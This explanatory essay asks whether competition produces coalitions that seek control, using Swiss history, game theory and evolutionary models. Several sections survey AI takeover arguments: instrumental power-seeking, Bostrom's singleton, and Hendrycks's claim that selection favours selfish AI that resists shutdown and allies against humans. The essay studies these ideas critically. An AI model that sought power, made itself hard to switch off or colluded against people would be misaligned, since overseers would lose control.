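# Do Cooperation and Competition Produce Coalitions That Seek Control?

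## What the question means: coalitions, goals and control

A coalition is a set of agents who coordinate their actions for a shared advantage, though each could in principle leave. Coalitions form wherever agents compete, including among states, firms, political parties, chimpanzees and, more recently, AI systems that act with some independence. Coalitions that cooperate well tend to beat rivals that cooperate badly, and some winners have gone on to rule people who never joined them. Political theorists, biologists and AI researchers all have reason to ask whether this sequence is a general pattern or is limited to some famous cases.

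The old Swiss Confederation is a famous case. In August 1291 three Alpine valley communities, Uri, Schwyz and Nidwalden, swore to help one another against anyone who did them violence. The Swiss government's *The Federal Charter of 1291* summarizes the Latin text, whose terms are modest. Each community would help the others at its own expense, only natives or residents could serve as judges, and every man would keep serving his overlord.

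Confederate troops beat a Habsburg army at Morgarten in 1315, and by 1353 five more members had joined, including the cities of Zurich and Bern. The Confederates then began to take land, conquering Aargau from Austria in 1415, according to *The Late Middle Ages and beyond*, a short history from the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA). Bern, Zurich and Lucerne split most of it, and the members ran the rest as "common lordships", taking turns to appoint the bailiff. *Shared Lordship, Authority, and Administration* (Head 1997) describes this arrangement in the County of Baden, where eight cantons (the modern word for the full members) came to rotate the office on a fixed two-year cycle. Sovereignty in that region meant above all the power to put people to death, along with rights over taxes, coinage and military service. Uri, one of the three founding valleys, also held a subject valley to its south,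 the Leventina. *A Timeline of the History of the Old Swiss Confederacy* records a 1755 revolt there against higher taxes and lack of representation, which Uri crushed.

Control here means the ability to decide what others do or get, whether or not they agree. The cantons had it over Baden. They had less of it over the countryside around the member cities, where some small towns could appoint their own officials, and even less over some of the "Associated Places", a few of which later left the alliance. Influence that rests on a bargain is different. Bern made many treaties under which a neighbour supplied troops in return for protection and access to the town's markets. A neighbour that accepted such an offer because it was a good one did not come under Bern's control by doing so.

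Those treaties also illustrate a second term, "goal-directed". A system is goal-directed if, when circumstances change, it changes its means to reach the same end. Bern extended its power westwards by treaty for generations, and in 1536 it and Fribourg took Vaud by force.

It is harder to say whether the Confederation as a whole had goals, even though historians write that the Confederates conquered Aargau. A group agent is a group whose behaviour is best explained by beliefs and goals of the group, not only by those of its members. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of termites. It is unreasonable to say that a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but ascribing that goal to the colony predicts the colony's behaviour very well. The paper follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing goals only where doing so helps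 prediction. By that rule the Confederation is a doubtful case. In the Italian wars the Confederates fought first for France and then, from 1510, for the Pope. They drove the French out of Italy in 1513, but they had never agreed on shared political aims and found the Duchy of Milan too much to administer. An observer could probably have predicted more by knowing what Bern and Uri each wanted than by asking what "the Swiss" wanted.

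Whether a group counts as a coalition is a matter of degree, because its members must be able to leave, and leaving can be more or less hard. Zurich tried something close to leaving the Swiss Confederation in the 1440s, when it allied with Austria against the other members. They fought it, and in the peace of 1450 Zurich gave up the Austrian alliance and agreed to make no more of the kind. Leaving was possible but very hard. When leaving becomes hard enough, a coalition has turned into a form of control over its own members.

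### The four steps

The claim that competition produces coalitions that seek control bundles together four claims:

1. Groups form.
2. Groups keep growing.
3. Groups acquire goals of their own.
4. Those goals include control of outsiders.

Each of the four can hold while the next one fails. Three valleys may form a defensive alliance, keep it at three members for a century and let it lapse when the enemy goes away. A market keeps growing, and its buyers and sellers coordinate through prices to their mutual advantage, but assuming that the market has a goal of its own doesn't help us predict anything. A company can have such a goal. It cuts costs in bad years and changes its products in good ones to stay in business, even as its owners and managers change, and it may do this for decades without trying to dictate terms to anyone. All four hold together only in something like an empire.

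A person can find each of the four steps plausible and still reasonably doubt that all four hold. To use invented numbers, if each step holds in four cases out of five, given the steps before it, all four hold in about 41 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If that share is only half for each step, all four hold in one case out of sixteen.

A coalition can, however, control outsiders even if the group has no goals of its own. If seven cantons each want a seventh of the revenue from a conquered district, their separate interests are enough to produce joint rule. Head remarks that Swiss historians, who tend to study one canton at a time, have mostly treated the subject territories as outside sources of wealth and prestige, which fits this reading. Whether the group had goals of its own may have mattered little to the people in the district, but it matters a lot for forecasting, since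 a coalition without such goals should stop conquering once the shares are no longer worth the fighting.

### Why cooperation pays

The argument that groups form usually starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do better by not helping the other, even though both would gain if they helped each other. For example, two valleys might both suffer raids. When raiders attack one, the other can send men or keep them at home. In each cell below, the first number is valley A's payoff and the second is valley B's.

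| | B helps | B stays home |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A stays home** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B helps, A gets 5 by staying home and 3 by helping. If B stays home, A gets 1 by staying home and 0 by helping. So A does better by staying home whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Both stay home and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had helped.

Repetition can make helping the better choice. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability *d*, and that each valley helps until the other fails to, then never helps again, a rule game theorists call "grim trigger". A valley that always helps can expect 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, or 3/(1 − *d*). A valley that stays home gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Helping is at least as good whenever *d* is one half or more. If *d* is 0.9, helping yields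 30 and staying home 14; if *d* is 0.2, the totals are 3.75 and 5.25, and the alliance fails.

The result depends on three conditions. People in each valley must remember who failed to come, or they won't know whom to punish. Each side must believe that the other would punish it for staying home. And there must be no known last round. If both sides know which round is the last, no penalty can follow it, so both stay home in that round. Neither then has anything to lose by staying home in the round before, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round.

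The pact of 1291 covered each of these points. It renewed an older accord and declared that its rules "shall endure forever". If a man defied a verdict and harmed a Confederate by doing so, all the other Confederates would force him to make good the damage. If two members quarrelled and one refused arbitration, the rest had to defend the other. The arbitration clause deals with a problem that doesn't arise in the two-player game. In a group of three or more, a member who responds to a defection by no longer helping punishes the innocent along with the guilty, so a larger group needs penalties aimed at the guilty.

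Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. Two valleys that never help each other are also in a stable position, since neither gains by being the only one to help. Under grim trigger, one messenger lost in the snow ends the alliance for good, so rules that allow for amends do better where mistakes are common.

Nothing in the game makes a group grow, either. If anything, the Swiss record suggests the opposite. According to the FDFA history, the members became more inclined to look after their own interests as the Habsburg danger receded, and the Confederation had to fight for its survival twice in the fifteenth century.

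The payoff table also leaves out third parties, and the word "cooperation" is most misleading when it is used loosely about cases that affect them. The members of a price-fixing cartel face the same dilemma as the valleys, and when they solve it, their customers pay higher prices. Hammond and colleagues use the word "collusion" for cooperation among agents in settings, such as markets, where other people do not want them to cooperate. Cooperation within a group can be what makes it dangerous to its neighbours. The Confederates, for example, stood by one another against the Habsburgs at Sempach in 1386 and Näfels in 1388, and the Habsburgs never fully recovered.

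Cooperation between groups is separate from cooperation within them, although the same table can describe it if the players are whole leagues. In 1499 the Confederation and the Swabian League, a rival alliance to the north, devastated the borderlands between them and then made a peace that marked out an area of influence for each. Evidence that close-knit groups beat loose ones, which biologists study as multilevel selection, is about cooperation within groups. It doesn't show whether the winners will then make peace with other groups or absorb them.

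### Why a single agent would want power

The last of the four steps, from having goals to seeking control, needs its own argument. The usual one draws on instrumental convergence, the thesis that individual agents with very different final goals would all find power and resources useful. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets it out for an AI system that makes plans from a model of the world and understands what power would bring it. Power helps with reaching objectives almost by definition, so a system that recognizes this has an incentive, other things equal, to gain and keep power. Another version of the argument is that the more options an agent has, the more likely it is that one leads to an outcome it prefers. Carlsmith takes a list of such useful intermediate goals from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who built on work by Steve Omohundro: staying in existence,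 keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. An OpenAI experiment offers a small illustration. Two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space, with rewards only for staying hidden or for finding the hiders, and both learned to seize and lock down the movable blocks and ramps. Carlsmith concedes that it is unclear how much planning these agents did.

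The argument begins with one planner that already has objectives, but a coalition may have none beyond those of its members. The members' desires for power also don't add up to a desire of the group. For example, when the last Count of Toggenburg died in 1436, Zurich and Schwyz both wanted the inheritance, and the war that followed nearly destroyed the Confederation. Conversely, Hammond and colleagues point out that power-seeking could be useful to a collective even where it is of no use to the individuals in it. Instrumental convergence therefore doesn't apply to a group until the third step is established. Even then, it doesn't fully support the fourth step, because power in Carlsmith's sense includes money, knowledge and computing capacity, which a group can accumulate without controlling what anyone else does. The argument also holds only "other things equal", and that condition can fail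 when neighbours fight back.

### When a parallel counts as evidence

Much of the debate relies on analogies, from empires to companies or from ant colonies to teams of AI agents. An analogy is evidence only to the extent that the two cases share whatever produced the outcome. For example, some people argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and that humans should therefore be wary of building anything more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds this argument suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, so the pattern weakens when the pair isn't chosen for its outcome. The selection pressures also differ, because people shape many parts of the process that produces AI systems, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Carlsmith adds that corporations,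 for all their reach, remain limited by human abilities and values in ways that a corporation without humans would not be.

The same applies to coalitions. A league that lost battles lost land, while a firm that loses customers shrinks, so a trait that helps with one danger may be useless against the other. Likewise, a limit on one coalition may not apply to another. Swiss expansion ended in 1536, and the FDFA account attributes this mainly to the Reformation, which split the cantons by religion and made a common foreign policy impossible. This is an example of coordination costs, which are what a group loses through disloyal agents, poor information, disagreement and the effort of keeping order. Agents without religious divisions would not face this limit, though they might well face others.

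The Swiss case is weakest on case selection. It illustrates the idea well but is poor evidence, because anyone looking for a village league that came to rule its neighbours would pick it. The Swiss government describes the alliance of 1291 as one of a type also found elsewhere at the time. Hardly anyone mentioned the alliance document for centuries, until it was rediscovered in the Schwyz archives in 1758. It became the official founding charter only at the end of the nineteenth century, when Switzerland was already a successful state. Leagues that broke up left no state to commemorate their founding, so they are easier to overlook.

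Some invented figures show how far this can mislead. Suppose a region has had 100 leagues, and 4 of them came to rule their neighbours. Another 6 ruling powers began as ordinary lordships, making 10 in all. A historian who works backwards from the powers finds that 40 percent of them began as leagues. But the question is about the share of leagues that became powers, which is 4 percent. To calculate that share, the historian needs a list of every league founded, including those that dissolved, stayed small or fell to someone else.

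The neighbouring Three Leagues, in what is now Graubünden, also acquired subject lands south of the Alps. So did the Valais, which Head calls another rural confederation, though it lost its Italian domain in 1515. But the three confederations were allies in the same mountains and took advantage of the same Italian wars, so they are closer to one case than to three.

### Three views

One view is that competition among groups favours those that cooperate internally and dominate outsiders, so we should expect coalitions that seek control to emerge, given enough time. A rival view is that competition rewards cooperation but keeps control-seekers in check, because weaker parties join forces against the strongest and large groups become hard to hold together. A third view is that competition can take control away from everyone, as each party gives up things it values to keep pace with the others,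 even if no coalition aims for this.

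## The view that competition produces coalitions that seek control

In *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin argued that a tribe whose members were always ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would beat most other tribes. People who expect competition to produce coalitions that seek control build on this idea. But inside any tribe, free riders, who leave the sacrifices to others, tend to live longer and have more children. Whether cooperators spread therefore depends on whether their advantage in competition between groups outweighs their disadvantage within the group.

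Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, found a simple condition for cooperators to come out ahead. Their model has *m* groups, each with room for *n* individuals. A cooperator pays a cost *c* to give another member of the group a benefit *b*, and a defector gives nothing. Individuals who do well in these exchanges reproduce faster, and their offspring stay in the group. A full group sometimes splits in two, and then another group, picked at random, dies out, so the number of groups stays the same. Groups of cooperators fill up sooner and therefore split more often. Selection favours cooperation if

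*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*

With 20 groups of at most 10 members, the right-hand side is 1 + 10/20, or 1.5, so help that takes 1 unit from the giver has to give the receiver more than 1.5 units. With 10 groups of at most 100, the right-hand side is 1 + 100/10, so the receiver has to gain more than 11 units. Small groups help cooperators because chance alone can fill a small group with them, and having many groups strengthens selection between groups.

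The formula is an approximation for populations with many groups. It assumes that there are only two types of individual, that nobody moves between groups, that splits are rare compared with births, and that the exchanges have only a small effect on how fast anyone reproduces. De Azevedo-Lopes and Traulsen later extended this work in *Multilevel selection in multitype populations* (2026), simulating microbes of 1,000 possible types with random payoffs between them. Dividing the population into more groups produced more pairings in which whichever type is already common takes over, and fewer in which both types can coexist. These effects depended on the details of the group structure, so the result about cooperation doesn't carry over directly to populations with many strategies.

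The condition also gives a reason to doubt that groups will keep growing, because mergers raise the threshold for cooperation. If 20 groups of 10 merge in pairs, the threshold rises from 1.5 to 3. If the resulting 10 groups of 20 merge in pairs again, it rises to about 9. A coalition that absorbs its rivals therefore weakens the pressure that made its members cooperate. To stay together, it needs something else, such as policing (suppressing members who gain at the group's expense).

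### How generosity and hostility can evolve together

In this model, cooperative groups grow faster, and randomly chosen groups disappear to make room for them. No group attacks another. The economists Choi and Bowles (2007) added fighting in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*. They wanted to know how early humans could have become both generous to members of their own group and hostile to everyone else, given that each trait puts the person who has it at a disadvantage.

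They simulated 20 groups of 26 adults, with sizes and migration rates chosen to resemble those of hunter-gatherers before about 7,000 years ago. Each person is either altruistic or not, and either "parochial" (hostile to other groups) or tolerant. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the whole group shares, so the altruist gets back less than a tenth of what they gave up. Tolerant people gain from peaceful dealings with tolerant people in other groups, and parochial people miss out on these gains. Only people who are both parochial and altruistic fight, because the others either aren't hostile to outsiders or won't risk their lives for the group.

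In every generation, each group meets another. The chance of a hostile meeting is 1 minus the product of the two groups' tolerant shares. If a meeting is hostile, the chance of war equals the difference between their shares of fighters. For example, suppose one group is 80 percent tolerant with 10 percent fighters, and the other is 50 percent tolerant with 40 percent fighters. The meeting turns hostile with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6, and a hostile meeting leads to war with probability 0.3, so the chance of war is 18 percent. War kills 14 percent of the fighters on both sides. If the stronger group wins, the share of the losing group's survivors who die is 2.5 times the difference in fighters, or 75 percent in this example, and children of the winners move onto the losers' land.

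Over many thousands of generations, the simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4 percent of people were parochial altruists and 24 percent of meetings were hostile. In the warlike state, two-thirds were parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. Neither altruism nor parochialism could spread alone, but they could spread together because groups with many fighters took over the land of groups with few. The population sometimes switched from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. The amount of killing in the warlike state was plausible, since war killed 3.6 percent of the population per generation, less than a third of an estimate for real societies of that period based on archaeology and ethnography.

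Choi and Bowles's model is probably the best formal support for the idea that cooperation inside a group and aggression towards outsiders go together. But much of the result comes from what they assumed about war. Groups have a fixed size unless they conquer, so altruistic groups cannot spread by peaceful growth as they do in Traulsen and Nowak's model. Evenly matched groups avoid war, which spares aggressive groups many of the fights that would harm them most. Groups always meet in pairs, so no third group can help the weaker side. The winners replace the losers instead of ruling them, so the model doesn't include control in the sense of deciding what living outsiders do or get.

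Choi and Bowles know of no evidence that the genes in their model exist, and they note that teaching can redirect or override human hostility to outsiders. *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism*, a 2020 paper, reviews studies of small-scale and industrialized societies and describes the evidence on whether the two traits go together as "mixed".

### How one victory makes the next more likely

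A group that conquers its neighbour gets land, people and revenue, which it can use in the next war. For example, the Swiss cantons' rule over Baden gave them rights over taxes and military service. This feedback is supposed to turn a local advantage into a general one. Choi and Bowles's simulation includes only part of it, because a victory creates another group of the same size and type but doesn't make the winning group larger.

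If each victory adds to a league's strength, the league can come to rule a whole region without planning to, just by wanting the next piece of land each time. Suppose that twelve equally strong leagues share a region and one of them fights the other eleven, one after another. Each defeated league adds its full strength to the winner's, and a side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the two sides' combined strength. The first league's chance of victory is 1/2 in the first war, 2/3 in the second and 3/4 in the third, and its chance of winning all eleven is 1/12, or about 8 percent. If size matters more, so that the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two strengths squared, the chance of winning all eleven is about 30 percent, and it rises to 59 percent once the league has won its first war.

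These figures assume that a conquered district yields more than its garrison costs, and that neighbours wait to be attacked one by one even when they can see what is happening. Both assumptions have often been false in history.

Such a process would end in what Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that this agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful AI system would all qualify. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton.

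One of Bostrom's reasons is that social organization has moved to higher levels over time, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies, and extending the trend leads to a single body at the top. Another is that a state or company might gain a decisive lead in a technology such as AI and use it to keep others from catching up. This is the same feedback as in the example of the leagues, except that the leader can stay ahead without conquering anyone. Support for a singleton could also grow gradually if people came to believe that only a singleton could stop arms races, especially after a catastrophic war. Bostrom points out that both the League of Nations and the United Nations followed world wars.

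Another of Bostrom's routes to a singleton is closer to the idea of a coalition. It starts with a moral code that requires its followers to treat one another better than outsiders. Once enough agents follow the code and can check who else does, outsiders have a selfish reason to join, and the code may spread to everyone. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the world, its followers amount to a singleton. This happens without conquest, although the last to join may have had little real choice.

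Bostrom's argument does not fit neatly with the argument from competition. If rivalry between groups is what makes their members cooperate, a singleton needs something else to hold it together, since it has no rivals. Bostrom suggests that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might let a singleton suppress every internal challenge, in which case it could last forever. But Bostrom also notes that wider use of cryptography could make some centralized singletons harder to form, and that people may resist creating one if the drawbacks and risks outweigh the benefits. The historical trend is weak evidence because it describes a single planet and much of its latest stage consists of organizations that states can leave.

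### Natural selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, applies the argument from competition to AI. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises hold, the most influential AI agents are likely to be selfish.

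For the first premise, Hendrycks uses three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI agents differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new systems from old ones, and customers adopt some systems more than others. Meeting these conditions shows only that selection takes place. To argue that selection overpowers developers' intentions, Hendrycks relies on competition among companies and among militaries. For example, an AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so a company that uses the less restricted AI may do better. As AI systems take over more decisions, including decisions about the next generation of AI, developers' intentions have less influence.

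The second premise calls an agent "selfish", as biologists do, if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often to the disadvantage of others, whether or not it intends to. If one AI system is easy to switch off and another is so tied into daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance, the second is more likely to survive. An agent that gains influence and resources can do more for its owner, so more people will want it or copies of it. Selection could therefore favour power-seeking even if nobody set out to build it into a system and the system never reasoned about why power is useful.

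Hendrycks also concludes that most of the processes that make animals cooperate would not make AI systems kind to humans. Helping those who help you makes sense only as long as they have something to offer. Selection between groups makes members kinder to one another and, in Hendrycks's view, more vicious towards outsiders, as in chimpanzees. Once humans add nothing to a group of AI systems, AI-only groups would outcompete mixed ones.

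The main objection concerns who decides which systems reproduce. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Hendrycks's best-known critics, Boudry and Friederich, grant that evolution can happen outside biology but argue that it can be more or less Darwinian. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compares AI to dogs, which people have bred to be friendly and obedient. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and concludes that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive, even sycophantic, with no desire to dominate. Hendrycks can reply that flattery is part of the problem, since a system that only appears useful may spread just as well as one that is useful.

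Boudry accepts part of Hendrycks's reasoning. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, one that works as well in computers as in carbon. He finds the argument from selection more serious than the one from instrumental convergence. He and Hendrycks disagree about whether AI systems will face that kind of selection. *Evolvable AI* (2026), by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, as they do with dogs, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Hendrycks expects competition to push AI towards the ecosystem scenario.

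A recent model suggests that the second premise holds only under some conditions. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) compare AI systems that use some of their resources to help humans with systems that use everything to copy themselves. Helping slows a system's spread, and if it only makes all humans richer, rival systems benefit too. But systems that share an underlying model or hardware can all fail at once, and they may then need humans to restore them. If people mainly restore the systems that helped them, helping works like insurance, and selection can favour it.

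The insurance stops working if people are too bad at telling helpful systems from selfish ones, or if AI systems become capable enough to restore themselves. Checking which systems deserve help also takes effort, and people who skip it get most of the benefits anyway, so the checking may die out. Lo and Zhao add that even when selection preserves some helpfulness, it may be too little for humans to survive. Their model therefore supports Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that no longer need people, but not for systems that still depend on people who can tell which ones are helpful.

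None of this shows that selfish AI systems would form coalitions. If selection makes AI agents exploit humans whenever they benefit from it, it should also make them exploit one another, which would make them poor allies. Hendrycks acknowledges this when he warns that evolution could produce a world of AIs in perpetual conflict, and he proposes a coalition of AIs, an "AI Leviathan", to restrain selfish ones. The argument that AI systems would ally against humans also assumes that they would treat one another as members of the same group. Hendrycks thinks this is likely because they are more similar to each other than to us. But groups could just as well form around a shared model or a shared owner, and some of those groups would include people.

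### From cooperating inside to seeking control outside

The argument is weakest where it moves from cooperating well inside a group to seeking control over outsiders. Traulsen and Nowak's groups cooperate without attacking anyone. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* points out that generosity to insiders and hostility to outsiders are independent preferences in Choi and Bowles's model. They end up together because the combination is an advantage in war, so the model gives little reason to expect both where groups compete by trading or by attracting members. Hendrycks's chimpanzees are only one species, and an obvious choice for anyone looking for examples of vicious groups.

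Defenders of the view can fairly reply that uncertainty about its neighbours is enough to make control useful to a group, even one that is neither hostile nor greedy. Suppose two leagues want only to survive. Surprise gives whichever attacks first a 90 percent chance of winning, and a failed attack ruins the attacker. A league that strikes first therefore has a 10 percent chance of ruin, while one that waits and is attacked has a 90 percent chance. Striking first is safer if a league thinks its neighbour is more than about 11 percent likely to attack (0.1 divided by 0.9). The neighbour faces the same odds, so each league's fear gives the other a reason to attack. Political scientists call the general problem, in which one side's efforts to be safe make the other less safe, the security dilemma.

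Selection could produce the same behaviour without anyone calculating its benefits. If groups that subdue dangerous neighbours survive more often than groups that trust them, most surviving groups will subdue their neighbours, whatever their members believe their reasons are.

The strength of this reply depends on whether attacking is easier than defending. If the two leagues had good walls and an attacker won only one time in ten, striking first would carry a 90 percent chance of ruin, and waiting at most a 10 percent chance. Both leagues would then stay at home, however suspicious they were. There may also be easier ways to be safe. Bern got troops from many of its neighbours by treaty, without having to rule them.

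The reply also changes the argument. If control is useful because groups are insecure, cooperation inside a group supplies the means to dominate others but not the motive. We should expect close-knit groups to seek control where they feel threatened and to leave their neighbours alone where they feel safe. The Swiss conquest of Aargau in 1415 is weak evidence either way, because the land belonged to an old enemy and was also worth having for its revenue. But a group that conquers for safety may find it hard to stop, because each conquest moves its border and brings new neighbours who have a reason to fear it.

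## The view that competition rewards cooperation and holds control-seekers back

Fear of a conqueror gives neighbours a reason to help one another, and people who think that competition holds control-seekers back expect them to do so. They expect an agent that offers good terms to gain allies rather than opponents. They agree that groups form and can grow, but they doubt that the most successful groups will be those that try to control outsiders.

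### The argument from biomass

One argument for this view, offered as speculation, measures power by biomass, the total weight of living matter. Plants, bacteria and fungi make up more than 99 percent of life by weight, so the argument adjusts roughly for size and speed. Humans then stand out among large animals. Ants and termites stand out among insects, since these two groups account for about 2 percent of insect species but most of the insect biomass. Ants and termites can't plan, but like humans, they can work with thousands or even millions of their own kind. Humans also cooperate across generations by passing on languages and tools that no individual could have invented alone. If cooperation is what made these species so successful, we should expect good cooperators, not power-seekers, to succeed in the future.

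The figures for mammals complicate the argument. Livestock make up 59 percent of the weight of all mammals, humans 36 percent and wild mammals 5 percent, according to Our World in Data. Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals* reports that cattle alone outweigh people, by 420 million tonnes to 390 million. People still have power over cattle, because farmers decide what cattle eat, whether they breed and when they die. The argument therefore counts livestock on the human side, but then about 60 percent of the weight it credits to human cooperation reflects human control over other species.

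Not all of those species benefited, either. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, and wild mammals about 60 million.

*Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for speed more carefully and gets a different ranking. It multiplies the biomass of each group of animals by the distance the group travels in a year. Humans came to about 4,000 gigatonne-kilometres, some 40 times the total for all wild land mammals, birds and land arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives). Walking alone came to 600, so humans would probably lead on land even without engines. But land arthropods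 outweigh birds by about 300 to 1 and only match them in movement, so ants and termites count for little on this measure. Fish came far ahead of humans, at about 30,000. Human movement has also grown 40-fold since 1850, and people's ability to cooperate has surely not grown that much. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the growth to larger populations, motor vehicles, fossil fuels and transport networks.

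Even if cooperation explains which species are common, that may not tell us much about agents that people design. Evolution proceeds by small steps, so it may never have reached a planner that would beat the cooperators, and engineers might build one directly. Alternatively, some physical limit may make it more efficient to spend an extra unit of energy on communicating than on thinking. Cooperators would then keep their advantage, but only as long as the limit also applied to new kinds of agents.

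### Can a good cooperator also seek power?

The argument from biomass comes with a bolder claim, that seeking power and cooperating are mutually exclusive. On this definition, cooperators look for dealings that benefit both sides, while power-seekers try to win zero-sum contests. An agent that plans well could be either. If selection favours cooperation more strongly than planning, the surviving agents may not be the power-seekers that instrumental convergence would lead us to expect.

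Cooperation and control-seeking exclude each other in a single dealing between two parties, but not once there is a third. The Swiss cantons, for example, cooperated with one another to rule Baden. An agent that wants power also has a good reason to be a reliable ally, since allies can help it gain power. A conquest in which one side gains only what the other loses can still lead to an order that produces more than before, at least for a while, which gives the conqueror an advantage over peaceful rivals.

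Critics also object that every cooperating system they can think of, from complex cells to tribes and insect colonies, arose among members who had to act together to survive fierce competition from outside. If cooperation arises this way, we have little reason to expect it to extend to outsiders.

Defenders of the view reply that symbiosis, a close association between species that often benefits both, is widespread in nature. Most land plants give sugars to fungi in their roots and get minerals in return, and both benefit without needing a common enemy. This is a good answer to the claim that cooperation always stops at the boundary of a group, but a weaker one to the worry about control, because a partnership can harm third parties and one partner can end up absorbing the other. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but can no longer live on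 their own.

Whether cooperation beats power-seeking also depends on the environment. Defenders list several conditions that favour it:

- Other powerful agents exist.
- Agents meet repeatedly and can easily hurt one another but not easily destroy one another.
- Their values overlap, or they can gain from trade.
- They can communicate quickly and in detail.
- They can commit themselves in advance, for example through a legal system or, in the case of software, by showing others their code.

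The game between the two valleys shows how much the condition about hurting and destroying matters. With a 90 percent chance of another round each time, a valley that always helped could expect 30, and one that stayed home could expect 14. Suppose staying home also has some chance, *k*, of leading to the other valley's destruction, after which the survivor takes its land and gets 4 in every later round instead of 1. Staying home is then worth 14 + 27*k*. If *k* is 10 percent, that is 16.7, still much less than helping. If *k* is above about 59 percent, staying home is worth more than helping.

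A coalition that keeps winning weakens these conditions. Each rival it absorbs leaves fewer powerful agents outside it and makes the rest easier to destroy. So there is more reason to expect restraint when many agents of similar strength compete than when one is already far ahead.

### When success breeds its own opposition

Biologists have a more general reason to doubt that one type will take over. Under frequency-dependent selection, how well a type does depends on how common it is. If a type does worse as it becomes more common, its success gives other types a chance to spread. For instance, a parasite that specializes in the most common host gives rarer hosts an advantage.

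The standard example for aggression is the hawk-dove game. Two animals meet over food worth 4. A hawk always fights for it, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that costs 10. A dove gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. Two hawks therefore average −3 each, since each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10. A hawk that meets a dove gets 4 and the dove gets nothing, while two doves get 2 each. If a share *p* of the population are hawks, the average payoffs are

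hawk: 4 − 7*p*
dove: 2 − 2*p*

When 10 percent are hawks, a hawk averages 3.3 and a dove 1.8, so hawks spread. At 80 percent, a hawk averages −1.6 and a dove 0.4, so hawks decline. The population settles at 40 percent hawks, where both do equally well. Researchers also use this game to study why some primates, such as rhesus macaques, have strict hierarchies while others, such as Tonkean macaques, are much more tolerant. *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies* links the difference to group size.

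This is limited comfort to anyone worried about control. Hawks never disappear from the population, and they stay below 100 percent only because the harm from fighting outweighs the value of the food. If the food were worth 12, two hawks would average 1 each, hawks would do better than doves at every frequency, and they would take over. Selection can also favour whichever type is already common, as it did in many pairings in De Azevedo-Lopes and Traulsen's simulations of microbes. The game also describes how common each type is, not how powerful any individual becomes, and a single ruler can control a population while remaining the only one of its type. Holding a ruler back requires others to fight together, which the doves in this game can't do.

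### How foragers stop would-be rulers

The best-known evidence that the weak can do this comes from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. Chimpanzees, gorillas and bonobos have dominance hierarchies, and so do people in chiefdoms and states, yet people in many small societies live more or less as political equals. Earlier anthropologists mostly explained this equality by circumstances that keep anyone from getting ahead. Nomads can't accumulate much property, for example, and people who often move between bands are hard to rule. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), Boehm objected that equality occurs in many different social and ecological settings. He argued that people create it on purpose, by joining forces to dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. He called the result a "reverse dominance hierarchy".

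In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), Boehm argues that humans are as inclined to dominate and submit as other apes, so the theory does not assume that people are naturally modest or dislike power. But each person also fears being dominated, and a coalition of the whole group makes it safe to act on that fear, which lets followers control their leaders.

Among the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert, people curb a hunter's pride long before he tries to rule. Boehm draws on the anthropologist Richard Lee, whose informants explained that a man who has killed a large animal must not announce it. He sits down in silence, and when someone asks, he says that he saw nothing, or "maybe just a tiny one". The people who come to carry the meat complain that he has dragged them out for a pile of bones. A healer told Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat comes to think of himself as a chief and of others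 as his servants, and that his pride will one day make him kill somebody. The rules for sharing meat also help. The owner of the first arrow to hit the animal hands out the meat, and because men often trade arrows, the best hunters don't always hand out the meat from their own kills.

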